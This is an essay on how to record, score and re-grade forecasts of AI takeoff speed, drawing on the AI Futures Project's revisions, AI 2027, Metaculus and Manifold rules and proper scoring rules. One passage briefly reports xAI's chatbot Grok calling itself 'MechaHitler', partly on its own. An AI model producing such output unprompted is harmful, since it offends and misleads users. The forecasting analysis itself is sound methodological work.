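The forecasters based their own view on both the filtered output and simpler methods. Most of the simpler methods put SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028, and the forecasters concluded that it would probably arrive in 2027. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving by the end of that year. Mowshowitz read the same report and their update, and gave SAR a somewhat less than 50% chance of arriving in 2027. The record should therefore have separate entries for the filtered model and for each person.

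### What if the forecast assumed no slowdown?

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began to assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, readers could take its figures either as allowing for a deliberate slowdown or as assuming there would be none. The difference can be large. Suppose a forecaster gives ASI a 30% chance of arriving within 12 months of AC if nobody slows AI down, but also sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that would rule this out. Allowing for slowdowns, the forecast is 80% of 30%, or 24%.

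For an older entry, such as Lifland's 30% from December 2025, the ambiguity affects the grade only if a slowdown occurs. If governments halt development and the window closes without ASI, a forecast that assumed no slowdown is void, while one that allowed for a slowdown gets a Brier score of 0.09. The record keeper should mark such entries as unclear and ask the forecasters what they meant. Their answers are much more reliable before a slowdown than after one, when they can see which reading gives the better result.

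"As fast as is technically feasible" is also too strict for a grader to take literally. A company that holds back a model for a month of safety tests isn't going as fast as it could, so almost any takeoff would violate the assumption and void the forecast. In November the forecasters wrote "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", which is easier to apply. It would be easier still with a threshold, such as a government order that stops the leading company from training new models for at least three months.

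The rule should also specify when the assumption applies. Suppose governments pause AI development in 2027 and lift the pause in 2029, and AC arrives in 2030. A forecast of the date of AC that assumed no slowdown is void. A forecast of the delay from AC to ASI could still be fair to score, because development was unrestricted after AC arrived. But the forecaster may not have accounted for the two extra years of chips that accumulated during the pause.

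If a pause begins in month 5 of the window, forecasts that assumed no slowdown become void. Under a constant hazard, the provisional log penalties are 0.15 for forecaster A and 0.04 for B. Resuming the clock at month 5 once the pause ends would be a mistake, because computing power and knowledge would have built up during the pause. Forecasters should make new forecasts for the second start.

In the same November post, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If the world took their advice, their forecasts for 2027 would be void rather than false. This isn't improper, since people often forecast what they hope to prevent, but it is a good reason for someone else to decide whether a slowdown has broken the assumption.

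### Should *AI 2027* be graded as a mode, a median or a scenario?

People arguing over *AI 2027* mostly disagree about what kind of statement it was. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) call the scenario their "best guess" and write, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." They also describe it as one of many possible futures. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal (most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later.

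A forecast's mode can come well before its median. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 17% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and less in every later year. The mode is 2027, but the median is early 2030, and the forecaster gives an 80% chance that the event doesn't happen in 2027. If 2027 passes without the event, that counts only slightly against the forecast, so a grader should score the 20% probability rather than whether the event happened in the modal year.

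One critic thought it disingenuous to publish a story set in the most likely year when Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. A co-author replied that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that changing the year of a nearly finished scenario would have taken a lot of work. The co-author considered it acceptable to use a mode as long as it wasn't an extreme date and readers knew it was a mode.

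Not every reader knew this. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, explained the choice at the launch and suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. But the note on the scenario's own page came more than seven months later. Readers could reasonably take the year as a prediction, since 2027 was in the title and accuracy was the stated goal, but it is not reasonable to keep grading it as a median now that the authors' medians are public.

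A detailed scenario also tends to include too few unlikely events. On AXRP, Lifland gave the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who picks the most likely outcome every month will never include it, although it has a 52% chance of happening at least once within two years. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review from a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, made a similar point. It put the loss of human control at the end of 2027 in the most likely story, but around 2030 or 2031 in the median story, because of unlikely events such as firm regulation. It predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast.

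That defence is more credible because MIRI made it in advance. It excuses a scenario that turns out somewhat too fast, but it doesn't excuse inaccurate medians. If AC hasn't arrived by 2035, Kokotajlo's 2028 median was a poor forecast, whatever the scenario was meant to be.

*AI 2027* as a whole has no probability attached, so a grader can't give it a Brier or log score. The grader can still measure its pace, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did, and score the probabilities its authors published separately. The takeoff forecast published with it needs its own grade. Lifland told AXRP that this forecast helped place the milestones relative to each other, but otherwise mainly explained the authors' reasoning. A close match between events and the story wouldn't show that the calculations behind the forecast were sound.

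### Scoring the model and the person

Lifland's figures from December 2025 are an example. The one-year and three-year probabilities define three possible outcomes. For each outcome, the model and Lifland get separate log scores, where lower is better.

| When ASI arrives | Model's probability | Lifland's probability | Model's log score | Lifland's log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months of AC | 26% | 30% | 1.35 | 1.20 |
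| In months 13 to 36 | 17% | 30% | 1.77 | 1.20 |
| Later or never | 57% | 40% | 0.56 | 0.92 |

The difference between the two scores shows whether Lifland's adjustment improved on the model. ASI in the first year would barely test the adjustment, because the two probabilities for that year are close. ASI in the second or third year would favour Lifland by almost two to one, while a longer takeoff would favour the model by about 1.4 to one. Either result would be weak evidence about whether to trust Lifland's adjustments in general.

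The forecast is both the model's and Lifland's, because the model's parameters contain his judgment. A grader can test the parameters by comparing one model's outputs for Lifland and Kokotajlo, and test the models by comparing two models' outputs for the same person. With Lifland's parameters, the AI Futures Model gave a 38% chance that takeoff from SC to ASI would be at least as fast as its predecessor's median, to which the predecessor by definition gave 50%. If takeoff is that fast, the older model scores better, with a log loss of 0.69 against 0.97; otherwise the newer one does, with 0.48 against 0.69.

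In April 2025, Lifland moved the median date for SC from the model's December 2028 to 2030. In December, Lifland thought the adjustment looked right because the new model gave later dates. Eleven months after that, Lifland expected SAR in 2027, which made the adjustment look wrong. Both times, Lifland was comparing one forecast with another, and only an outcome can settle whether the adjustment was right.

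A good score also doesn't show that the reasons for an adjustment were right. Lifland expected AI to speed up chip production and the wider economy, and raised the three-year figure mainly for that reason. If ASI arrives in month 20 through better software alone, Lifland's forecast will score better than the model's even though faster chip production didn't contribute. Lifland could test the reason by also forecasting how much faster chip production will grow in the first two years after AC.

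## Which version counts when the forecaster changes their mind?

A forecaster may have published several probabilities for the same outcome by the time the trigger is reached. A grader can score the first, the last one before the trigger, one published after it, or an average weighted by how long each was current.

Suppose forecaster C gives ASI a 30% chance of arriving within 12 months of AC, holds that view for 18 months, and then raises the figure to 50%. AC arrives six months later. After a month of studying how it happened, C moves to 60%.

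| What the grader scores | Brier, if ASI comes in time | Brier, if not |
|---|---|---|
| First version, 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Last version before AC, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both of these, weighted by time | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Version issued after AC, 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The 0.43 is an average of penalties, 18/24 × 0.49 + 6/24 × 0.25. If the grader averaged the probabilities instead, C would have a reason to lie. When C came to believe 50%, announcing 100% would have brought the average of the old and new figures closest to 50%.

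Scoring the first version rewards accurate long-range forecasts, which people planning years ahead need. But C then gains nothing by publishing a revised forecast, and cautious forecasters may wait to publish until they know more.

Scoring the last version before the trigger rewards people who follow events closely, but it ignores their earlier forecasts. Someone could announce 90% for two years to get attention and correct it shortly before AC without hurting their score. Pruss (2026), in *Forward-looking scoring rules*, proves that a proper score stays proper when it applies to the probabilities someone will hold after seeing more evidence. It may no longer be strictly proper, because two people who disagree about how likely some evidence is, but agree on what to conclude from it, get the same score once the evidence is in.

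The last-version rule also changes what a forecast probability means. C's 50% counts only if AC arrives before C's next revision, so C does best by publishing the chance of a fast takeoff if AC arrives *now*, but most readers would take the number as an average over all the start dates C thinks possible. The rule also makes the score sensitive to the start date. If a judge dates AC seven months earlier, the 30% becomes the last version before the trigger, and C's penalty for a success rises from 0.25 to 0.49, while the time-weighted penalty rises only from 0.43 to 0.49.

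### Fixing the weights in advance

Metaculus averages scores over time. In its example, a question is open for five days and resolves "yes." A forecaster makes no prediction on the first day, then predicts 40% on the second, 70% on the third and 80% on the fifth. The 70% also counts for the fourth day because a forecast stands until its author replaces it. On a scale where 50% earns 0 points and certainty in the right answer earns 100, the daily scores are 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, for an average of 27. If a question resolves early, the remaining days count as zeros. Metaculus compares this to treating every day as a separate question, with a weight that nobody can change afterwards.

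Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, show what happens without those zeros. Good Judgment Open and related sites averaged Brier scores only up to the day a question resolved. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks' time, and otherwise won't happen during the year the question is open. If it happens, the forecast for those two weeks makes up the whole score. If it doesn't, the same forecast makes up only 2/52 of the score. The best report for the first two weeks is therefore

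0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) = 74%,

from someone who believes 10%. Sempere and Lawsen point to a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, on which the crowd's probabilities started out too high, as this incentive would predict. They doubt that anyone inflated them deliberately.

A triggered forecast has the same weakness if the grader averages over the time until the trigger, because nobody knows how long that will be. Suppose AC is equally likely to arrive after 6 months or after 24. ASI has a 50% chance of following within a year if AC comes early and a 10% chance if it comes late, so an honest forecast today is 30%. But a forecast that stands for the first six months gets full weight if AC comes early and only a quarter of the weight if it comes late, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 42%.

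The grader can fix this by giving each month before the trigger the same weight, however many months there turn out to be. C's total penalty for a success is then 18 × 0.49 + 6 × 0.25 = 10.3, which the grader can divide by any number chosen beforehand. Dividing by 24 *because* AC took 24 months is harmless when comparing C with someone who forecast over the same period, but it distorts incentives if forecasters know about it in advance. Pruss similarly finds in theoretical work that a sum of proper scores is proper over a fixed series of moments, but may not be when the number of moments is random.

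Prizes create a different temptation, which is to report probabilities the forecaster doesn't believe. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which one forecaster, facing 30 others, knew the true probabilities. Reporting them honestly put that forecaster in the top three 13.5% of the time, and distorting two of the answers raised this to 17.3%. With ten or more questions, distorting any one answer gained much less. A contest on takeoff would probably have fewer than ten independent questions, so a prize for the best score would be a bad idea.

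Competition also discourages people from explaining their revisions. One of Metaculus' ten best forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less often after "realizing that it's better for me not to share." That is a loss for takeoff forecasts because explanations often show whether the forecaster revised the start date or the delay.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The AI Futures Project has published its revisions and most of its reasons. These are its two lead forecasters' own medians:

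| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI: 2028 | SC: 2030 |
| December 2025 | AC: late 2029 | AC: early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC: mid-2028 | AC: mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC: November 2027; SAR: about the end of 2028 | AC: January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR: during 2027 | SAR: during 2027 |

The milestone changes from row to row, so a grader can't treat each column as a series of answers to one question. The first version of the AC forecast dates from December 2025. (Lifland's figure for that month comes from the April 2026 post. In December, Lifland had given mid-2032, so it is safer to store each version when it appears than to rely on later summaries.)

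These forecasts moved later during 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts, Lifland's median for TED-AI moved from 2031 to 2033 in July, after corrections to the timelines model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. By November it was 2035, because of early results from the new AI Futures Model. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to 2030 over the same months, as events fell behind the *AI 2027* scenario. When the AI Futures Project released the new model in December, it reported that its median for full coding automation had moved roughly three to five years later. Most of that shift came from better modeling of how AI would automate AI research, rather than from an equally large slowdown in AI progress.

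In April 2026 the forecast dates moved back toward the present. According to the AI Futures Project, the length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing faster than expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought AC required from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the doubling time stays at four months, that change alone brings AC about six months closer, roughly a third of his total shift.

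The simplest new method in the August revision subtracts one from the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that the result keeps doubling at a fixed rate. Kokotajlo estimated that the current speedup was 2, that the doubling time was five months, and that the speedup would be 20 at AC. The result must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The full model gave an earlier date because growth speeds up as AC approaches.

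Kokotajlo was struck that methods based on speedup, revenue and task length all gave him nearly the same date. Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views, so the agreement deserves less weight than it would if the three results were independent. That month they also switched to assuming no deliberate slowdown, which could make a date earlier without any news about AI.

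METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for the November revision. Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated, which pointed to SAR in late 2027. SAR is more demanding than AC, so Lifland's median for SAR in August can't have been earlier than January 2030. That median moved by at least two years in under three months.

### A new start date is not a new delay

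None of those figures is a takeoff forecast. Forecaster A's numbers show how much a calendar forecast can move while the takeoff forecast stays the same. A originally gave AC a 20% chance of arriving at the start of 2027 and a 30% chance at the start of 2028, which implied an 18% chance of ASI by the end of 2028. Suppose news about coding leads A to change those chances to 50% and 20%. The implied figure becomes

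0.50 × 0.47 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.30.

A still gives ASI a 30% chance of arriving within 12 months of AC, so the record should show no revision to that forecast. It would also be fair to report that A's probability of ASI by the end of 2028 had jumped from 18% to 30%.

A could also have kept the old chances for AC and raised the 12-month figure from 30% to 50%, leaving the 36-month figure at 60%. The implied chance of ASI by the end of 2028 would then have risen to 26%. A reader who saw only the calendar forecast could not tell which belief had changed.

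The two kinds of revision are harder to separate when the delay depends on the start date. Suppose a forecaster gives ASI a 40% chance of arriving within a year of AC if AC comes early and a 20% chance if it comes late, and considers both start dates equally likely. The overall chance is then 30%. If the forecaster later decides that an early start is four times as likely as a late one, the overall chance rises to 36%, even though the 40% and 20% haven't changed. The grader should check those separate figures before recording a change of mind about takeoff.

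A single post can revise both the start date and the speed of takeoff. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AC moved earlier, but Lifland and colleagues also changed their model to include the time it takes to train a new AI before a company can benefit from better algorithms, which made takeoff somewhat slower. The two changes partly offset each other in the forecast date of ASI, so that date alone doesn't show the size of either. In April, the medians for AC and TED-AI had both moved earlier by about a year and a half. That looks like a start-date revision, although Kokotajlo had also made small changes that sped up his forecast takeoff.

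### What the trigger itself reveals

A forecaster who said 30% before AC may be right to give a different probability on the day it arrives. The 30% covered every way AC might come about, and the forecaster now knows which one happened and when.

Suppose A thinks there is a 25% chance that the first AC will also be good at choosing experiments, in which case ASI has a 60% chance of following within a year. Otherwise the AC will be good only at coding, and the chance is 20%. A's overall forecast is therefore 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.20, or 30%. When AC arrives and turns out to be good at choosing experiments, A raises the forecast to 60%. This change is consistent with the original forecast, which already included a 60% chance for that case.

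The grader should score both figures. If ASI arrives in time, the 30% gets 0.49 and the 60% gets 0.16. As with any late one, the grader should compare the 60% forecast only with other forecasts made after AC.

We can also calculate how much the information improves the expected score. Before AC, A expects a Brier score of 0.21 on the 30% forecast. A forecast updated on AC's arrival has an expected score of 0.25 × 0.24 + 0.75 × 0.16 = 0.18. The improvement of 0.03 equals the average squared change in A's probability, 0.25 × 0.30² + 0.75 × 0.10².

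### When is a revision a fault?

If A expects the figure to be higher next month on average, A should raise it today. A rational forecaster can therefore expect to change their mind, but can't expect the forecast to rise or fall on average. In the example above, if A would move to 60% after one kind of AC and to 40% after the other, the original 30% was too low, because every possible discovery would raise it.

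This rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, and a triggered forecast can break it even if the forecaster has done nothing wrong. Suppose AC has a 25% chance of arriving at the end of this year, a 25% chance at the end of next year, and a 50% chance of never arriving. A forecaster gives ASI a 40% chance of following within 12 months if AC comes this year and a 20% chance if it comes next year, for an overall figure of 30%. At the end of this year, the figure will become 40% if AC has arrived and 20% if it hasn't. AC has a 75% chance of not having arrived by then, so the forecaster can expect the figure to fall to 25% on average. The chance that AC arrives *and* ASI follows within 12 months is 15% now and will still be 15% on average at the end of the year, so a grader looking for predictable revisions should check that figure instead.

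Median dates can also drift without any fault in the forecasting. If AC has the same chance of arriving every month, then each month without it moves the median a month later. Lifland's median for TED-AI moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. A run like that is a good reason to ask whether the next revision was predictable, but it doesn't prove a fault, because several pieces of surprising news can all favor an earlier date.

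#### A test for changing one's mind too much

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) offers a test of rational updating that doesn't require the grader to know what the forecaster learned. It measures movement as the sum of squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. No uncertainty remains once an event resolves, so total movement should on average equal the initial uncertainty.

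A's calendar forecast began at 18%, so its expected movement is 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.15. If A moves to 30% and 2028 ends without ASI, the total movement is 0.12² + 0.30² = 0.10. If ASI arrives by then, the total is 0.12² + 0.70² = 0.50. Neither result is suspicious, because the rule applies to the average over many forecasts.

Movement in a single forecast counts against its author only if it is extreme. By Augenblick and Rabin's formula, a rational forecaster who starts at 18% has at most a 5% chance of exceeding a total movement of about 2.1. To reach that total, A would have to swing between 20% and 60% about 13 times, which would take more than three years of quarterly updates. The true limit is probably lower, but too *little* movement in one forecast can never show that its author is irrational. A rational forecaster may grow more confident in tiny steps. For example, if a politician will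 win unless they blunder, confidence in the win can rise slightly with each day of the campaign that passes without a blunder.

The test is more useful with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3, which would take about 15 resolved forecasts that started at 30%. They applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved their forecasts too much on one event tended to do so on others. A record keeper could therefore learn something about how a takeoff forecaster revises from their resolved forecasts on other subjects, long before AC arrives.

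The test can't be applied to median dates, because no amount of movement in an expected value can be called excessive without knowing how uncertain the forecaster was. In August 2026, according to Lifland and colleagues, Lifland's 80% interval for AC ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030. A two-year shift would therefore mean much less for Lifland than for Kokotajlo.

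The test also can't settle the argument over the November revisions. Tadepalli thinks people updated too quickly. Mowshowitz also worries that some went too far, but thinks many of the updates made up for not having listened earlier to what Anthropic and OpenAI reported about their own progress. Someone who ignores evidence for months and then catches up can still pass Augenblick and Rabin's test, because their probabilities look like those of a rational person who heard the news late.

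*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If takeoff forecasters are similar, their small quarterly adjustments are more likely to be excessive than a large revision after strong evidence. Tadepalli disputes whether METR's report was strong evidence about takeoff, and not only about its start date.

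## What should the record contain, and when should a grade be changed?

An entry should contain everything a stranger would need to grade the forecast, and the record keeper should complete it before the trigger occurs. After that, the keeper should change a grade only to correct a wrong fact or a misreading of the source, and should keep the old grade visible. If forecasters redefine a milestone, the keeper should open a new entry and leave the old one unchanged.

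### A complete entry

Forecaster A's 12-month figure, which is Lifland's from December 2025, is a good test because its source is clear on some points and silent on others. A keeper could record it like this:

| Field | Entry | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words | "I change AC to ASI in <1 year from 26% to 30%" | Source |
| Source | AI Futures Project, post on its new model, with a saved copy | Source |
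| Date and version | December 2025, first version | Source |
| Kind of statement | Lifland's all-things-considered forecast (the model's 26% has its own entry) | Source |
| Trigger | AC, by the December 2025 definition | Source |
| Outcome | ASI, by the December 2025 definition | Source |
| Judge | Three people with access to the company; the median of their dates counts | Keeper's choice |
| Window | Less than 12 months from the start date | Source |
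| Probability | 30% | Source |
| Background assumption | No government order stops the leading company from training new models for three months or more | Keeper's reading; source unclear |
| Expiry date | 31 December 2040 | Keeper's choice |
| Scoring rule | Brier score, with the log score beside it | Keeper's choice |

The keeper needs a saved copy because web pages change. The post has two corrections dated 8 January 2026, both in its comparison with the older model. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues edited their supplementary materials to match their new policy on slowdowns. The AI Futures Project also changed the default forecast on the model's website from Lifland's parameters to Kokotajlo's, after newspapers mistook the old default for Kokotajlo's forecast. If a record of the old default only linked to the site, readers would now find Kokotajlo's forecast there instead of Lifland's.

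The trigger itself has two possible readings. The AI Futures Project's test for AC imagines an AI "dropped into present day" that can use 5% of the company's computing power. If "present day" means December 2025, the AI must do the job with 5% of what the company had then. If it means the day of the test, the AI may have many times as much computing power, and AC arrives sooner. A judge could apply the second reading more easily, since nobody can go back to 2025 to run the test, but the keeper should note that this is a choice.

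### When the source leaves something out

The keeper can fill in the judge, the expiry date and the scoring rule without much changing what the forecaster claimed. Guessing what the forecaster meant is riskier. The AI Prophecy Index (2025), a public tracker of 56 predictions by three forecasters, lists Cotra's estimate of the time between automated AI research and uncontrollable superintelligence as about 12 months, possibly anywhere from six months to six years. A keeper could make this scorable by treating 12 months as the median and the range as an 80% interval. But the keeper would have chosen the 80%, and readers might blame Cotra if it scored badly.

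Marking such guesses prevents this. Lifland did so when reconstructing past forecasts for the AI Futures Project. Some sources gave only a year, so Lifland counted "2030" as the middle of 2030 and stated that rule above the list. For 2018, the only figure available for Kokotajlo was a 30% chance by 2040. Lifland wrote that this "maybe means something like 2070 median", making it clear that the median was a rough guess.

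A record keeper shouldn't invent a missing probability. The AI Prophecy Index lists a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that superintelligence will arrive within a year of AGI, but gives no probability. Recording it as 100% would risk an infinite log penalty for a claim he may have considered 70% likely. If a forecaster doesn't provide a probability when asked, the keeper can still note whether the prediction came true, but should leave it out of the Brier and log averages.

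When a gap could change the grade, as with Lifland's background assumption, the keeper should choose one reading for the official grade and publish the grade under the other reading next to it. Lifland's main stated reasons for the 30% were technical, such as AI speeding up chip production, which supports the reading in the table. The supplementary materials at the time supported the other reading, so it's a close call.

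### Moving an entry between states

The rows about slowdowns apply only to forecasts that assume there won't be one.

| What happens | Old state | New state |
|---|---|---|
| The judge dates the trigger on or before the expiry date | Pending | Running, from the start date |
| The expiry date passes without the trigger | Pending | Void |
| A slowdown begins and ends before the trigger | Pending | Pending, with a note |
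| The trigger occurs during a slowdown | Pending | Void |
| The outcome arrives inside the window | Running | Resolved, yes |
| The window closes without the outcome | Running | Resolved, no |
| A slowdown begins inside the window | Running | Void |

The third row applies if the forecaster ruled out a slowdown only during the window. If the forecaster ruled one out for the whole period from publication onwards, an earlier slowdown voids the entry. After any slowdown, the keeper should ask whether the forecaster still stands by the number, and record any changed number in a new entry.

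ASI could also arrive before AC. An extremely capable AI that needed half the company's computing power could be an ASI without meeting the 5% limit for AC. Manifold's market on AGI and superintelligence polls handles the equivalent case by resolving "yes" if the superintelligence poll gets its majority first. A takeoff record could do the same and treat the delay as zero.

#### Pending entries and expiry

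On Metaculus, a forecast whose trigger hasn't occurred is an open question. A question by casens on the months between weak AGI and superintelligence accepts forecasts until 2150. The AI Prophecy Index instead sorts its predictions by calendar year, with Aschenbrenner's under 2028 and Cotra's under 2033. It leaves open predictions out of its hit rate, and its note on Cotra's is correct that the period hasn't begun. But if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, an editor working through that year's list could easily mark Aschenbrenner's prediction wrong, even though its period would not have begun.

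A market can avoid the pending state. Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* defines a fast takeoff as one in which ASI and major disruption follow AGI within six months, and takes bets on the date. One of its answers, "After 2030 / Never", stood at 84%. That answer wins if takeoff is slow or if AGI is late. Bettors know this from the start, so the market is fair to them, but it can't replace a forecast of the delay after AGI.

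Triggered forecasts need an expiry date because otherwise someone has to maintain the entry and find judges for it indefinitely. In December 2025 Lifland gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. If the takeoff forecast expired in mid-2032, there would be an even chance that nobody ever scored it, but few keepers will still be working in 2085. If it expired at the end of 2040, it would have about a 60% chance of being tested, assuming a constant hazard after mid-2032. Every forecast with the same trigger should expire on the same day so that the keeper can't retire an awkward one early.

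Expiry applies only to the trigger, so if AC arrives in November 2040, the 12-month window still runs into 2041. Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series of 33 questions, shows why a record should spell this out. The series ends on 2 January 2036, but if AGI arrives in 2032, the five years won't be up until 2037. A forecaster would want to know whether the question would still be scored. The series handles its background assumption better, by stating once that its questions assume AGI doesn't cause human extinction unless they indicate otherwise.

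#### Void entries and unclear outcomes

Voiding a forecast is legitimate when a rule set in advance requires it. *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a user-written guide on Manifold, generally discourages cancelling markets but accepts it when the market's criteria require it, as with an election bet that is cancelled if either candidate dies before the vote.

The rule must cover successes as well as failures. If a pause begins in month 5 and a company reaches ASI in month 9 anyway, the forecast should still be voided, even though the event happened. If the keeper counts successes during a pause but voids failures, forecasters gain by reporting higher probabilities than they believe. With a 20% chance of a pause, and ASI arriving in one paused case in ten, someone who believes the probability is 30% without a pause would do best to report about 32%. Metaculus warns of the same fault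 in questions that can realistically resolve only as "yes" or annulled.

Void entries should stay visible, because deleting them would hide how often a forecaster's assumptions had failed. Metaculus, for example, still has a page for *How many people will step down of OpenAI's Executives or Board*, with its 21 forecasters and the label "Annulled".

Some predicted events only partly happen. *AI 2027* predicted no more chatbot incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, and a footnote limited this to behaviour that users hadn't deliberately prompted. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of users and partly on its own. Lifland and Kokotajlo left open how far this should count. The Manifold guide suggests resolving such cases to a probability, such as 75% yes. A forecast of 30% would then get a Brier score of (0.30 − 0.75)² = 0.20. A grader could instead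 average the scores for "yes" and "no" with weights of 75% and 25%, as for an uncertain start date, which gives 0.39. With these weights, the second score is 0.19 higher whatever the forecast, so both methods rank forecasters identically. A record should still use only one of them, because mixing them would distort its averages.

### One entry, three futures

In one possible future, the panel dates AC to 1 March 2028 and ASI arrives ten months later. In a second, the panel gives AC the same date, but on 1 August governments order the leading company to stop training new models for a year. In a third, AC does not arrive before the expiry date.

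| | ASI in 10 months | Pause in month 5 | No AC by expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running from | 1 March 2028 | 1 March 2028 | Never |
| Final state | Resolved, yes, on 1 January 2029 | Void from 1 August 2028 | Void from the end of 2040 |
| Brier score | 0.49 | None | None |
| Log score | 1.20 | None (provisional 0.15) | None |
| Brier score if the 30% allowed for slowdowns | 0.49 | 0.09 if no ASI by 1 March 2029 | None |

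If ASI arrives in ten months, the model's separate entry of 26% resolves too, with a slightly worse Brier score of 0.55.

The unclear background assumption matters only in the pause case. The keeper should note the order on 1 August but wait until the pause has lasted three months before voiding the entry, because a shorter pause wouldn't break the assumption. The provisional score stays in the log but doesn't count toward Lifland's average.

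If AC hasn't arrived by expiry, Lifland's takeoff forecast gets no score, but the forecasts of AC's date still get scored. The 10% forecast for mid-2027 gets a Brier score of 0.01, and the 50% forecast for mid-2032 gets 0.25. If AC then arrives in 2043, the keeper can write the delay beside the void entry but shouldn't score the takeoff forecast. Otherwise, keepers could score only the expired forecasts that turned out well.

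### When a fact was wrong

Suppose that in the first future the panel sees new internal test results in 2030 and moves the AC date back to 1 December 2027. The delay is now 13 months instead of ten, so the forecast fails and its Brier score changes from 0.49 to 0.09. The log should give both start dates, both scores, the evidence and the names of the people who decided.

Metaculus can re-resolve a question when the first resolution was an error given the information available at the time. That standard is too narrow for AC, because a company may keep the best evidence private for years. A takeoff record should also allow grades to change when new evidence appears, perhaps with a time limit such as five years after resolution. The limit would let people eventually rely on the grades.

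Some corrections are predictable. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, which covers disputes on the betting site Polymarket, describes car-racing markets where people tried to settle bets on early results that protests and penalties could still change. Metaculus notes that an election question can avoid this problem by resolving on the first call and specifying a re-resolution if the final count differs. A keeper could similarly label every grade provisional until the panel publishes a final start date.

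### When the keeper misread the source

Suppose that, in the future with a pause, someone finds a January 2026 message in which Lifland explains that the 30% allowed for government slowdowns. The keeper had assumed it didn't. If ASI hadn't arrived by 1 March 2029, the keeper changes the entry from void to resolved, with a score of 0.09.

The message is good evidence because it predates the pause. When someone complains after a question closes that its criteria were unclear, Metaculus demands stronger evidence if nobody raised the problem while the question was open. It makes sense for a takeoff record to be stricter and, once the outcome is known, to let only evidence that existed beforehand change a reading.

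The keeper should follow the forecast's text when it is clear and use other evidence to choose between readings that the text allows. Metaculus compares its criteria to a legal contract and follows the text wherever it can, since many people forecast on the same words and grading by a private meaning would be unfair to them. A published takeoff forecast has one author, so the author's intention deserves more weight than it would on Metaculus. But readers had only the words, and if a forecaster could always appeal to a hidden meaning, the keeper could never grade the forecast wrong.

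That evidence can include how people understood the words at the time. Polymarket Guide's *Market Clarifications* describes a bet on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit before July 2025. The rules didn't define "suit", but people generally agreed in discussions and disputes that it meant a Western-style suit. It is better to settle what terms mean early. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet that a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish made mainly from cultured animal products for under $100 by the end of 2021. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as regular, as selling or even as a restaurant, and the bettors needed an arbiter.

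### When the definition changed

The April 2025 takeoff forecast measured the time to ASI from SC. By December, the AI Futures Project had made AC its main coding milestone instead. The April entry should keep SC as its trigger, and the December forecast should have a separate entry, because switching the April trigger to AC would mean grading a forecast that nobody made. Suppose AC arrives in March 2028, SC in September 2028 and ASI in June 2029. ASI then arrives nine months after SC, which is shorter than the April forecast's median of 13 months, but 15 months after AC, which is longer.

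New wording isn't always clearly a new definition. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues used the informal definition of AC and also applied it to their original model, so they evidently thought they were restating the old milestone. Since the informal and exact versions can give different dates, the December entry should keep the exact test published with it, and the August wording can help only where that test is unclear.

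A new probability also needs a new entry. The AI Prophecy Index has a single entry for Cotra's forecast of the length of software tasks that AI will be able to do by the end of 2026. It grades the March version, more than 100 hours, and mentions the January median of 24 hours only as background. If the true figure were 60 hours, the March forecast would be too high and the January one too low, so a single verdict couldn't cover both.

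### Can a keeper use re-grading to favour a side?

Any rule for changing grades can be abused. Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket Clarification* describes a dispute over whether a qualifying strike had taken place, in which some users accused a participant of asking for official clarification only when it would help him. A keeper who has argued publicly for a fast takeoff would face the same suspicion after changing a start date to a later one.

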